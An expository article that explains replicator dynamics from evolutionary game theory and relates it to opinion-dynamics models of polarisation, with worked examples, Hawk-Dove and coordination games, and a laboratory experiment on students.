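# Replicator dynamics and the polarisation of opinions

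## Shares, payoffs and opinions: the background

Replicator dynamics is a set of mathematical models from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members fare better or worse depending on what the others do. Under its central rule, the replicator equation, a type becomes more common when it does better than the population average and rarer when it does worse. Opinion dynamics developed mostly separately, as physicists, sociologists and computer scientists modelled how people's opinions change as they hear from one another. Some models of how a person takes in neighbours' opinions nevertheless have the same mathematical form as the replicator equation, and in those models a mild leaning can grow into an extreme one. Whether this helps explain how a society splits into opposed camps is a harder question, and stating it properly requires some vocabulary from both fields.

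### Shares and payoffs

A population of 100 animals might contain 50 of type A, 30 of type B and 20 of type C, where the types differ in how they behave when two animals want the same food. A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shares always add up to 1. Each type also has a payoff, or fitness in biology, which sets how fast the type grows. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) defined payoff as the rate at which each animal of the type adds new animals, so a payoff of 2 means 2 new animals per animal per unit of time.

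Suppose the payoffs are 2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The average payoff weights each type's payoff by its current share, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8. This is lower than the plain mean of 3 because the most common type has the lowest payoff. The difference matters for type C, whose payoff equals the plain mean but is above the weighted average. A type's payoff advantage is its payoff minus the average payoff, which is −0.8 for A, +1.2 for B and +0.2 for C. Weighted by the shares, the advantages sum to zero (−0.4 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0). So unless all the types present have equal payoffs, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it.

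If the animals meet at random, A's payoff can change with its share of the population. If an A animal gets 1 from meeting another A and 3 from meeting any other animal, its payoff when A is half the population is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, as above. If A's share fell to 0.2, its payoff would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6.

The same arithmetic can describe one person's habits. A commuter who cycles on half of all days, takes the bus on three days in ten and drives on the other two has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If cycling is worth 2 to her, the bus 4 and the car 3, her average payoff is again 2.8. Taylor and Jonker pointed out that the mathematics is the same whether the shares describe a population of animals that each stick to one behaviour or players who each mix several. But if type B takes over the animals, the whole population has become uniform, whereas if the bus takes over the commuter's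 week, one person has settled on one option and her neighbours may have settled on others.

### Opinions and influence weights

When there are only two options, a person's opinion can be described as two shares that add up to 1, so one number is enough to record it. For example, in a town debating whether to close its main street to cars, a resident who gives closing a weight of 0.7 gives keeping it open a weight of 0.3. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) treat opinions this way in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*. They represent an opinion as a number from 0 to 1, which is the degree of support for the position at 1, and the remainder is the support for the position at 0.

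The scale from 0 to 1 is one of several ways to represent opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists models with yes-or-no opinions, the five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the scale from 0 to 10 that the European Social Survey uses, and scales with no end points. The scale from 0 to 1 is convenient, but it gives the same value, 0.5, to a resident with no view on the main street and a resident torn between two strong arguments.

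In these models, a social network is a record of who listens to whom and how much. Each person has influence weights, one for their own opinion and one for each person they listen to. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe them as a finite resource that each person divides among themselves and others. Shares also add up to 1, but they are divided among options rather than people. Influence can be one-way. For example, a resident may give the mayor a weight of 0.4 while the mayor gives the resident a weight of 0. Dandekar and colleagues instead give each tie a strength, which can be any positive number and is the same in both directions. Dividing each strength by the total for a person's ties gives weights that add up to 1.

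### The averaging rule

The simplest thing people could do with such weights is to average. Under the averaging rule, which goes back to John French and Morris DeGroot, each person moves to the weighted mean of their own and their neighbours' opinions:

new opinion of person i = w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + … + w_in × x_n

Here x_j is the present opinion of person j, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j.

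Suppose Ruth's support for closing the street is 0.6 and Sam's is 0.9. Ruth gives her own opinion a weight of 0.75 and Sam's 0.25, while Sam weights the two equally. After one round of averaging, Ruth's opinion is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675 and Sam's is 0.75. After a second round, they are about 0.694 and 0.713. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both opinions approach 0.7.

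Ruth and Sam are both supporters, but under the averaging rule neither can move beyond the more extreme of their two opinions. Ruth moves a quarter of the way to Sam's opinion, and no weight between 0 and 1 could carry her past him. The same is true in a larger group. The weights add up to 1, so a weighted mean cannot be above the highest opinion that goes into it or below the lowest. Each round therefore starts from a range no wider than the last, and nobody ever leaves the range of opinions with which the group began.

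Usually the range also shrinks to a point. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if everyone keeps at least a little weight on their own opinion, the network always reaches consensus provided that at least one person influences everybody else, directly or through others. The self-weight condition is needed because if Ruth and Sam each put all their weight on the other, they swap opinions for ever. Stubborn people, who put all their weight on themselves, can also block consensus. Someone who listens equally to herself, to a stubborn neighbour at 0.2 and to a stubborn neighbour at 0.9 ends at 0.55, and the three never agree.

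Dandekar and colleagues prove a related limit. They square the gap in opinion across each tie in the network, multiply it by the strength of the tie and add up the results. Averaging never raises this total, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. They concede that the measure ignores gaps between people who have no tie, and that for some networks averaging does raise the total over all pairs. For example, four people hold opinions of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The outer two listen only to themselves, and each of the middle two puts a weight of 0.8 on a different outer neighbour and 0.2 on their own opinion. After one round the opinions are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and after two they are 0, 0.02, 0.98 and 1. The sum of squared gaps over all six pairs rises from 2 to 3.28 in the first round. So averaging can sort moderates into two camps, but only if the camps do not listen to each other and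 someone already stands at each end, because averaging cannot create more extreme opinions than people already hold.

### Abelson's question

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson studied a version of averaging in which opinions move continuously instead of in rounds. He found that opinions converge unless part of the network is cut off from the rest. They still converged when he let the strength of the pull between two people depend on their opinions, because even a weak pull draws people together. A very broad class of models led to agreement, but field studies of communities in dispute had found opinions in two opposed clusters. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get that result from a model, and researchers have continued to ask.

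The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked a similar question in 1997, and Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) discuss the two together in *Models of Social Influence*. Axelrod wanted to know why differences do not all disappear if people grow more alike whenever they interact. Stubborn people or a disconnected network can explain this. Abelson's question is harder because answering it requires a process that can move people further apart. Dandekar and colleagues criticise the many variants of averaging that end in disagreement on these grounds. These models explain why people fail to agree, but the opinions in them do not drift further apart than they were at the start.

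*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) covers several candidate assumptions that have appeared since, including bounded confidence, opinion reinforcement and biased assimilation. Under bounded confidence, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Under opinion reinforcement, exchanges strengthen the side a person already favours. Under biased assimilation, people more readily accept what fits their present opinion. Bounded confidence mainly helps with Axelrod's question, because people who ignore one another stay apart without moving further apart. The replicator equation appears in models based on the other two.

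### Four outcomes and one movement

People use "polarisation" to mean several different things, which causes much confusion. Suppose four residents start with mild and evenly balanced views on the main street: Ana at 0.3, Ben at 0.4, Chloe at 0.6 and Dan at 0.7. The table shows some of the views they could end up with, along with two measures that Starnini and colleagues discuss. The first is the average distance from the neutral 0.5. The second is a spread (twice the standard deviation) that is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the residents are at each end of the scale.

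| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Distance from neutral | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Moderate consensus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting disagreement | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Extreme consensus | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Polarisation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

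Lasting disagreement means only that differences in opinion persist. Here the differences are slightly smaller than at the start. Polarisation is a state in which separate groups hold opinions near opposite ends of the scale, or the process that leads there. Extreme consensus is a state in which everyone holds the same extreme opinion, and it can be distinguished from polarisation only by the spread of opinions, not by their distance from neutral. Opinions scattered evenly over the whole scale have a spread of about 0.58, which Starnini and colleagues suggest as a dividing line between consensus and polarisation.

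Hardening happens to a single opinion, when it shifts towards 0 or 1 beyond the opinions that prompted the shift. If Chloe and Dan talk and Dan comes away at 0.8, he has hardened, because neither of them held a view that strong beforehand. A moderate who moves from 0.5 to 0.1 under the influence of a neighbour at 0 has not hardened, because the neighbour's opinion was already more extreme. From the starting opinions above, the group cannot reach either of the last two rows unless somebody hardens. It reaches extreme consensus if all four harden towards 1, and splits into two camps if Ana and Ben harden towards 0 instead.

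Other writers define polarisation differently. Social psychologists use "group polarization" when a group that deliberates moves together towards a more extreme view, which in the terms above is hardening and often extreme consensus. Dandekar and colleagues call a process polarising whenever their tie-by-tie total goes up, even if nobody ends near 0 or 1. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, looked for four separate trends in twenty years of survey data: more dispersed opinions, more two-peaked opinions, a stronger correlation between people's views on different issues, and a wider gap between social groups. With a single issue and no group labels, only the first two can arise.

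### Where the two kinds of model came from

French, a social psychologist, proposed the averaging rule in 1956 as a way to measure power, meaning how much each member's starting opinion counts in the group's final one. He used equal weights, so each person takes the plain mean of the opinions they can see. In a chain of three people, the middle person's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the final one and each end person's for 2/7. DeGroot, a statistician, published the general version with unequal weights in 1974, as a procedure for experts who want to pool their judgements. Each expert held a probability for every possible outcome of an experiment. These probabilities add up to 1, as the shares of a population do.

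The replicator equation grew out of work on why animals of the same species so seldom injure each other seriously. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulation to show that restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species. Their main tool was the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a mix of behaviours such that any small group that switched to another mix would do worse than the rest. This definition specifies when a mix is stable, but not how a population reaches it. Taylor and Jonker described that process in 1978 by letting each type grow at a rate equal to its payoff. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, traces the name "replicator dynamics" to a paper he wrote with Peter Schuster in 1983, and notes that researchers in genetics, ecology and the chemistry of early life had independently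 arrived at equations of the same form. Geneticists had been using one since the 1930s.

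## The replicator equation and why it widens gaps

The replicator equation follows from the growth rule that Taylor and Jonker assumed. If n_i is the number of animals of type i and f_i is the type's payoff, then

rate of change of n_i = f_i × n_i

In the earlier population of 50 animals of type A, 30 of type B and 20 of type C, with payoffs of 2, 4 and 3, type A adds 100 animals per unit of time, type B 120 and type C 60. The whole population grows by 280 animals per unit of time, or 2.8 per animal, which is the average payoff. The same holds for any population, because adding up f_i × n_i over all types and dividing by the total number of animals N weights each payoff by its type's share. So if F is the average payoff, N grows at the rate F × N.

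### From headcounts to shares

A type's share is x_i = n_i / N, and both parts of this fraction change over time. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, applies the quotient rule of calculus at this point. It gives the growth of the top divided by N, minus the share times the growth rate of the bottom:

rate of change of x_i = (f_i × n_i) / N − x_i × F = x_i × f_i − x_i × F

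Taking out the common factor x_i leaves the replicator equation:

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (f_i − F)

The term in brackets is the type's payoff advantage. It is multiplied by the type's share because a more common type has more members reproducing. In the example, A's share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4 per unit of time, B's at 0.3 × 1.2 = +0.36 and C's at 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04. Type A gains 100 animals per unit of time but loses share because the rest of the population is growing faster.

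The derivation still holds when payoffs change with the shares, as they do in many games. Mathematical biologists often measure payoffs directly. For example, *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour* (2016) derives the same equation for types of cell in a dish, using the growth rates from the experiment as the payoffs.

### Growth in generations

Some populations reproduce in separate generations. In that case it is convenient to let the payoff count everything an animal leaves to the next generation, including itself if it survives. Each generation then multiplies a type's headcount by its payoff and the total headcount by the average payoff, so

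new share = old share × payoff / average payoff

A type A animal that survives and adds 2 others leaves 3 animals, so the payoffs in the example become 3, 5 and 4, with an average of 3.8. The next generation has 150 of type A, 150 of type B and 80 of type C. A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.395, B's rises from 0.3 to 0.395, and C's rises from 0.2 to 0.211.

Subtracting the old share from the new one gives x_i × (f_i − F) / F, which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation divided by the average payoff F. The discrete form therefore always moves a share in the same direction as the continuous form. Taylor and Jonker note that the two paths get closer as F grows, because each step is smaller.

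### What leaves the shares alone

The changes in the shares always add up to zero, because each change is a type's payoff advantage over the average, weighted by that type's share. One type can gain share only if others lose it.

In the continuous form, adding the same constant to every payoff changes nothing, because the average rises by the same constant and the bracket stays the same. Carvalho's lecture slides, *Evolution in Games*, give all types the same background birth and death rates, and both cancel out. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows that the added amount can even vary with the state of the population, provided it is the same for every type at any moment. If a famine cut all growth rates by 3, the population of 100 animals would shrink, but the shares would follow the same path as in a good year.

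The discrete form does not have this property. If every animal in the example leaves 10 more descendants, the payoffs are 13, 15 and 14, and A's share drops only to 0.471 in one generation instead of 0.395. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, treat such a constant as a background payoff, and the larger it is, the less the differences between types matter in each step. Doubling all payoffs leaves the discrete form unchanged but makes the continuous form run twice as fast. The continuous form therefore depends on the differences between payoffs, while the discrete form depends on their ratios.

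A type with a share of zero stays at zero, whatever its payoff would have been, because its rate of change is a multiple of its share. *Replicator Dynamics*, an online textbook chapter, includes a version of the equation with mutation, in which some of a type's offspring belong to another type, so a missing type can appear.

### The ratio of two shares

Dividing the replicator equation by x_i gives the growth rate of the share, which is f_i − F. It is also the rate of change of the natural logarithm of x_i, since a logarithm changes at the proportional growth rate of the number inside it. The same is true of any other type j, whose logarithm changes at the rate f_j − F. Subtracting one from the other removes the average payoff:

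rate of change of ln(x_i / x_j) = f_i − f_j

The central result about the equation is that the logarithm of the ratio between two types' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. The shares of these and other types affect this rate only through those two payoffs. In the example, type C has an above-average payoff and is gaining share, but type B's payoff is 1 higher, so C's share is shrinking relative to B's.

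If the payoffs are fixed, the difference on the right never changes, and the ratio grows or shrinks exponentially:

x_i / x_j = (starting ratio) × e^((f_i − f_j) × t)

The ratio of the best type's share to any other type's share therefore grows without limit. Since the shares add up to 1, the best type's share must approach 1 and the rest must approach 0. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, describes the case of two types as a simple mathematical version of "survival of the fittest". With any number of types, the one with the highest fixed payoff takes over the population, however rare it was at the start and however small its lead, provided that it was present at all. If two types tie for the highest payoff, they take over together, and the ratio between their shares never changes.

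Suppose two types each have a share of one half and their payoffs differ by 0.1, whether they are 1.1 and 1 or 5.1 and 5. After 10 units of time the ratio of the shares is e^1, or about 2.72, so the type with the higher payoff has a share of 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. After 20 units the ratio is 7.39 and the share is 0.88, and after 50 units the ratio is 148 and the share is 0.99. The population goes from an even split to near uniformity even though the payoff difference stays at 0.1.

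For two types, the replicator equation simplifies to

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (difference in payoffs)

where x is the better type's share. The product x × (1 − x) is largest at one half and falls towards zero at either end, so the share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, quickest in the middle and slow again as it nears 1. If the better type in the example starts at 0.01 instead of 0.5, it needs about 46 units of time to reach one half and another 46 to reach 0.99.

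The replicator equation steadily shifts the ratio of the two shares towards the type with the higher payoff, but it does not always widen the gap between them. During the first 46 units, the gap narrows because the type with the higher payoff has the smaller share. Once that type has the larger share, the gap widens and never narrows again.

### Chance in small populations

All of this treats shares as changing smoothly. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that this requires either an infinitely large population or reading each share as an average over many populations. In a real population, chance also affects the shares. Krug illustrates this with the Moran model, in which the population has a fixed size. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and one individual chosen at random dies.

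Suppose the two types have payoffs of 1.1 and 1, and each starts with half the population. Krug's formula gives the better type a 99% chance of taking over in a population of 100, but only 62% in a population of 10. If the better type starts as a single individual in a large population, it leaves no lasting line of descendants about ten times in eleven. Under the replicator equation, every such newcomer takes over. The equation is therefore a poor guide to whether a better type gets started, though it works well once that type is fairly common in a large population.

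### Why the average payoff rises

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. With fixed payoffs, the replicator equation gives a version of this in a few lines. The average payoff F is the sum of x_i × f_i over all types, so it changes only because the shares change:

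rate of change of F = sum of f_i × x_i × (f_i − F)

Since the weighted payoff advantages add up to zero, subtracting F times their sum changes nothing, and it turns the expression into

rate of change of F = sum of x_i × (f_i − F)²

This is the variance of the payoffs, that is, the average squared payoff advantage. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.76. A variance cannot be negative, so the average payoff never falls, and it rises whenever two types that are present have different payoffs.

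The table follows the three types through time, with their payoffs fixed at 2, 4 and 3.

| Time | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.26 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 0.205 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 3.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.892 | 0.081 | 3.87 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.964 | 0.032 | 3.96 | 0.05 |

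Type C grows until the average payoff reaches 3, its own payoff, and then shrinks because the average has risen above it. The variance in payoff is largest at about the same moment, when the worst and best types are equally common. It then falls, and the average payoff rises more and more slowly towards 4. The ratios between the shares grow throughout this process, which ends when every animal is of type B and the variance is zero.

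*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that the gain per generation in the discrete form is the variance divided by the average payoff. With payoffs of 3, 5 and 4, the variance is again 0.76 and the average is 3.8, so the average rises by 0.2 to 4.0. The paper concludes that Fisher's theorem is wrong if fitness means the number of descendants per generation, but right if it means an instantaneous growth rate, which is what Fisher had in mind. The discrete and continuous forms have the same end point. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that the average in the discrete form keeps rising until only types with the highest original payoff remain, though this is guaranteed only without mutation.

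A more serious restriction applies when the payoffs themselves change. The average payoff then changes because both the shares and the payoffs are changing, and only the part due to the shares equals the variance. Baez describes the long argument that followed. Several later writers, beginning with George Price, argued that Fisher had meant only the part due to the shares.

An example from Sigmund shows how much difference it makes. Each of two players decides whether to give the other a gift worth 15, at a cost of 5 to the giver. If x is the share of givers in the population, a giver's payoff is 15x − 5 and a non-giver's is 15x. Non-givers always get 5 more, so by the ratio law they take over. But the average payoff is 10x, so it falls to zero as they do. When half the population are givers, the variance in payoffs raises the average at a rate of 6.25, but both types' payoffs fall at a rate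 of 18.75, so the average falls at a rate of 12.5.

Baez offers a replacement that holds even when payoffs change. If each share's rate of change is squared and divided by the share, the results always add up to the variance of the payoffs. This total measures how fast the whole set of shares is moving. For the 100 animals it is 0.16 / 0.5 + 0.1296 / 0.3 + 0.0016 / 0.2 = 0.76. So a difference in payoffs always changes the make-up of the population, but does not always make it better off.

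### Above-average payoffs and above-average shares

In the replicator equation, "deviation from average" means the deviation of a type's payoff from the average payoff, not of its share from the average share. This is why type A shrinks fastest even though it is the most common of the three.

Two simple rules do act on the shares themselves, or on any other set of numbers. Let m be the plain mean of the numbers and k a positive constant. Under attraction to the mean, each number moves towards m at a speed proportional to its distance from it:

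rate of change of x_i = −k × (x_i − m)

Under repulsion from the mean, each number moves away from m instead:

rate of change of x_i = +k × (x_i − m)

In both cases the deviations add up to zero, so m stays constant. Subtracting the rule for x_j from the rule for x_i removes m, which leaves the gap x_i − x_j changing at a rate of −k times its size under attraction and +k times its size under repulsion. Over a time t, attraction therefore multiplies every gap by e^(−kt), shrinking it toward zero, while repulsion multiplies it by e^(kt), so it grows without bound unless it starts at zero.

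Here are the three types after one unit of time under each rule, with k = 1.

| Type | Start | Replicator equation | Attraction to the mean | Repulsion from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.786 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.680 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.284 | −0.029 |

Attraction and repulsion don't depend on the payoffs. Attraction brings all three types towards a third each, and repulsion favours A because A was the most common at the start. Repulsion also gives C an impossible negative share. The replicator equation cannot do this, because the factor x_i slows a share's change as the share approaches zero. Repulsion makes the differences between shares grow exponentially, whereas the replicator equation makes their ratios grow exponentially, and a ratio between two shares can grow forever while both stay between 0 and 1.

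For opinions, attraction to the mean is a continuous version of the averaging rule in which everyone listens equally to everyone. Repulsion from the mean does the opposite, and it would split the four residents in the main street debate. Ana and Ben, at 0.3 and 0.4, are below the mean of 0.5 and would move down, while Chloe and Dan, at 0.6 and 0.7, would move up. With k = 1, Ana would reach 0 and Dan would reach 1 after about 0.92 units of time. After that, their opinions would leave the scale, so a modeller who uses this rule has to add something that stops them at the ends.

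## When the replicator equation closes gaps instead

If payoffs are fixed, the type with the highest payoff always takes over. But a type's payoff often depends on how common the type is. A driver who keeps left does well where most drivers keep left, while a shop that sells umbrellas does better when fewer other shops sell them. The replicator equation can then close gaps as well as widen them, depending on how payoffs change with the shares.

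### Four cases for two types

Let type A have a share of x and type B the rest, 1 − x. A's payoff advantage is then (1 − x) × (f_A − f_B), which gives the two-type form of the replicator equation used earlier:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (f_A − f_B)

As long as both types are present, the direction of change depends only on which type has the higher payoff.

Now suppose that members of the population meet at random in pairs. An A gets a from meeting another A and b from meeting a B, while a B gets c from meeting an A and d from meeting another B. Then

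f_A − f_B = (a − c) × x + (b − d) × (1 − x)

When A is rare, almost everyone it meets is a B, so the payoff difference is close to b − d. When A is common, the difference is close to a − c. It changes linearly with A's share of the population, so it can cross zero at most once. The signs of these two numbers therefore determine the outcome, unless one of them is zero.

| A's lead when rare (b − d) | A's lead when common (a − c) | Outcome |
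|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | A takes over |
| Negative | Negative | B takes over |
| Positive | Negative | Stable mixture of A and B |
| Negative | Positive | A takes over if it starts above a tipping point, otherwise B does |

In the gift-giving example, giving costs 5 whatever the other player does, so both numbers are −5 for givers and they disappear. When the signs differ, the two payoffs are equal at the share

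x* = (b − d) / ((b − d) + (c − a))

If A does better when rare, x* is a stable mixture, because A has the lower payoff and shrinks above x*, and has the higher payoff and grows below it. If A does better when common, the payoffs are reversed and x* is a tipping point. A population exactly at x* would stay there, but any deviation, however small, grows until one type is left.

### Coordination games

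In a coordination game, an option's payoff rises with the share of people who choose it, so these games have tipping points. In the simplest version, each option's payoff equals its share. With two options, A and B, where x is the share choosing A, the payoff difference is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, and the tipping point is one half. If matching on A gives twice the payoff of matching on B, the difference is 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1, and the tipping point falls to one third. A population that starts with 30% on A still ends with everyone on B, although everyone would get twice as much if they all chose A.

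With three options things are slightly less obvious. Suppose the payoffs are again equal to the shares, and A, B and C start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The average payoff is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, which gives these rates of change:

A: 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.345) = +0.022

B: 0.35 × (0.35 − 0.345) = +0.002

C: 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.345) = −0.024

Like type C in the fixed-payoff example, option B grows at first and then shrinks once the average payoff has overtaken its own.

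| Time | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.345 |
| 0.67 | 0.417 | 0.351 | 0.233 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.346 | 0.192 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.300 | 0.117 | 0.443 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.898 |

When payoffs equal shares, the ratio law implies that the logarithm of the ratio between A's share and B's changes at a rate of x_A − x_B. This rate is positive from the start and keeps growing, so the option with the largest starting share always wins.

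*Models of self-organizing inequality* (2021), a set of university lecture notes, describes a coordination game between two groups, in which blue players meet only red players. If both choose A, the blue player gets 4 and the red player 1. If both choose B, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The replicator equation applies to each group separately, with payoffs that depend on the shares of the other group choosing A and B. Blue players do better with A when more than a third of red players choose it, but red players do better with A only when more than two thirds of blue players choose it.

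In the discrete form used in the notes, both groups end on A if the share of blues who choose A and the share of reds who choose A add up to more than 1, and both end on B if they add up to less than 1. The groups reach the same convention without anyone planning it, although they prefer different ones. The convention tends to persist because anyone who abandons it alone is worse off. A shock can change it only if it moves the sum to the other side of 1. Near that boundary, chance can do the same, as simulations in *Models of self-organizing inequality* with 50 players in each group illustrate.

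### Hawk-Dove in one population

In an anti-coordination game, an option has a higher payoff when fewer others choose it. The standard example is Hawk-Dove, which describes animals contesting a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. When two Hawks meet, the fight reduces their combined payoff by C, so each gets (V − C) / 2 on average. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs are as follows.

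| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A rare Hawk meets mostly Doves and does better than they do by 1. When nearly everyone is a Hawk, a Hawk does worse than a Dove by 1. If x is the share of Hawks, the payoff difference is ½ × (V − C × x) = 1 − 2x, so

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (1 − 2x)

The share of Hawks settles at V / C, or one half. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 72% after 2 units of time and 55% after 5. If it starts at 10%, it rises to 28% and then 45%. The gap between the shares of Hawks and Doves therefore closes whichever type starts in the majority. At the stable mixture the average payoff is ½, whereas it would be 1 in a population of only Doves.

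This mixture is also an evolutionarily stable strategy, the notion that Maynard Smith and Price introduced. The exact definition has two parts. Let f(s, t) be the payoff of a strategy s against opponents who use t, where a strategy can be a mix such as "Hawk half the time". Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, either

f(s, s) > f(t, s)

or

f(s, s) = f(t, s) and f(s, t) > f(t, t)

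So a newcomer must either do worse against the residents than the residents do against each other, or do equally well against them but worse against its own kind than the residents do against it. Against the half-Hawk mix, Hawk and Dove both get ½, so every newcomer ties with the residents and only the second condition can rule it out. *Replicator Dynamics* proves that it does. If the newcomers play Hawk with probability w, the residents do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do against each other by (C / 2) × (V / C − w)², which here is 2 × (½ − w)² and is positive for every w except one half.

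In the two-option coordination game with payoffs equal to shares, each option is evolutionarily stable when everyone chooses it, but the tipping point, a half-and-half mix, is not. Newcomers who always choose A do as well against the residents as the residents do against each other. But newcomers get 1 against other newcomers, while residents get only ½ against them, so A can spread.

As Taylor and Jonker's remark about mixed behaviour implies, a share of one half may mean that every animal plays Hawk half the time, or that half the animals always play it and the rest never do. This ambiguity is a limitation for studying polarisation, because the gap between the shares is zero in both populations, but individuals are moderate in the first and committed to opposite options in the second.

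### Two populations that meet only each other

Suppose instead that two troops of monkeys contest food only with each other, never among themselves. If x is the share of Hawks in one troop and y the share in the other, then

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (1 − 2y)

rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × (1 − 2x)

The payoffs are the same as before, and both rates are still zero when each troop is half Hawk. But a small difference between the troops now grows. If the shares of Hawks start at 0.55 and 0.45, the first troop meets slightly more Doves than Hawks, so its Hawks do better than its Doves and increase. The other troop meets slightly more Hawks than Doves, so its Doves increase. After about six units of time the shares are 0.95 and 0.05.

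By the ratio law, this always happens unless the troops start out equal. The logarithm of the ratio of Hawks to Doves changes at a rate of 1 − 2y in the first troop and 1 − 2x in the second. The difference between the two logarithms therefore changes at a rate of 2 × (x − y), so whichever troop starts with more Hawks keeps pulling ahead. Two troops that both start at 0.3 would rise together to one half and stay there. If one starts at 0.31 instead, both rise at first, but eventually that troop approaches all Hawks and the other approaches all Doves.

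In the example, x and y always add up to 1, so 1 − 2y equals 2x − 1, the payoff difference in the coordination game with payoffs equal to shares. Although the game rewards being different from one's opponents, each monkey does best by behaving as most of its own troop does, because each troop adapts to the other.

At the end one troop is all Hawk and its members get 2 each, while the other is all Dove and its members get 0. The average is 1, twice as much as in the single population, because nobody fights. This is polarisation, with each troop uniform and the two at opposite ends. It requires each side to do better by being unlike the other. Two groups on a social network can polarise for a different reason, when people's views harden mainly through listening to others in their own group.

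### A laboratory test with people

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They set V = 12 and C = 18 and added 3 to every payoff, so a Hawk earned 15 against a Dove and nothing against another Hawk, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. A single population should settle at two thirds Hawks. Two populations should split, with one playing Hawk and earning 15 each and the other playing Dove and earning 3, so half the students had a strong reason to resist the split.

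The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. At the start of each period, the software randomly assigned each student one of two options, neutrally labelled A and B. Students could then switch at any time while watching their own earnings and the average choice of their opponents. In ten of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the session was split into two halves, and each student played only against the other half. Half of the sessions began with one arrangement and half with the other. Students knew that both arrangements were possible but not which one applied.

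The table compares the predictions with the researchers' estimates for the end of a period. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk share between the two halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
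| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The 21-point gap predicted for one population arises by chance, because two arbitrary groups of six rarely contain the same number of Hawks. In the two-population periods the gap was almost three times as large and still growing after two minutes. On average, one student in the Hawkish half and one or two in the other half still went against the predicted split. The halves contained the same students throughout, so differences in temperament between the halves cannot explain why they behaved alike in one arrangement and diverged in the other.

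The split seems to need time. Oprea and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Friedman that used 10 to 16 rounds instead of continuous play. In it, two populations came within one player of the predicted split in only 14% of cases. In their own experiment, the share of Hawks also jumped for the first 10 to 15 seconds, even in later periods when students could have returned immediately to the previous split. They suggest that this may have been a kind of vendetta between the two sides that faded as its costs mounted.

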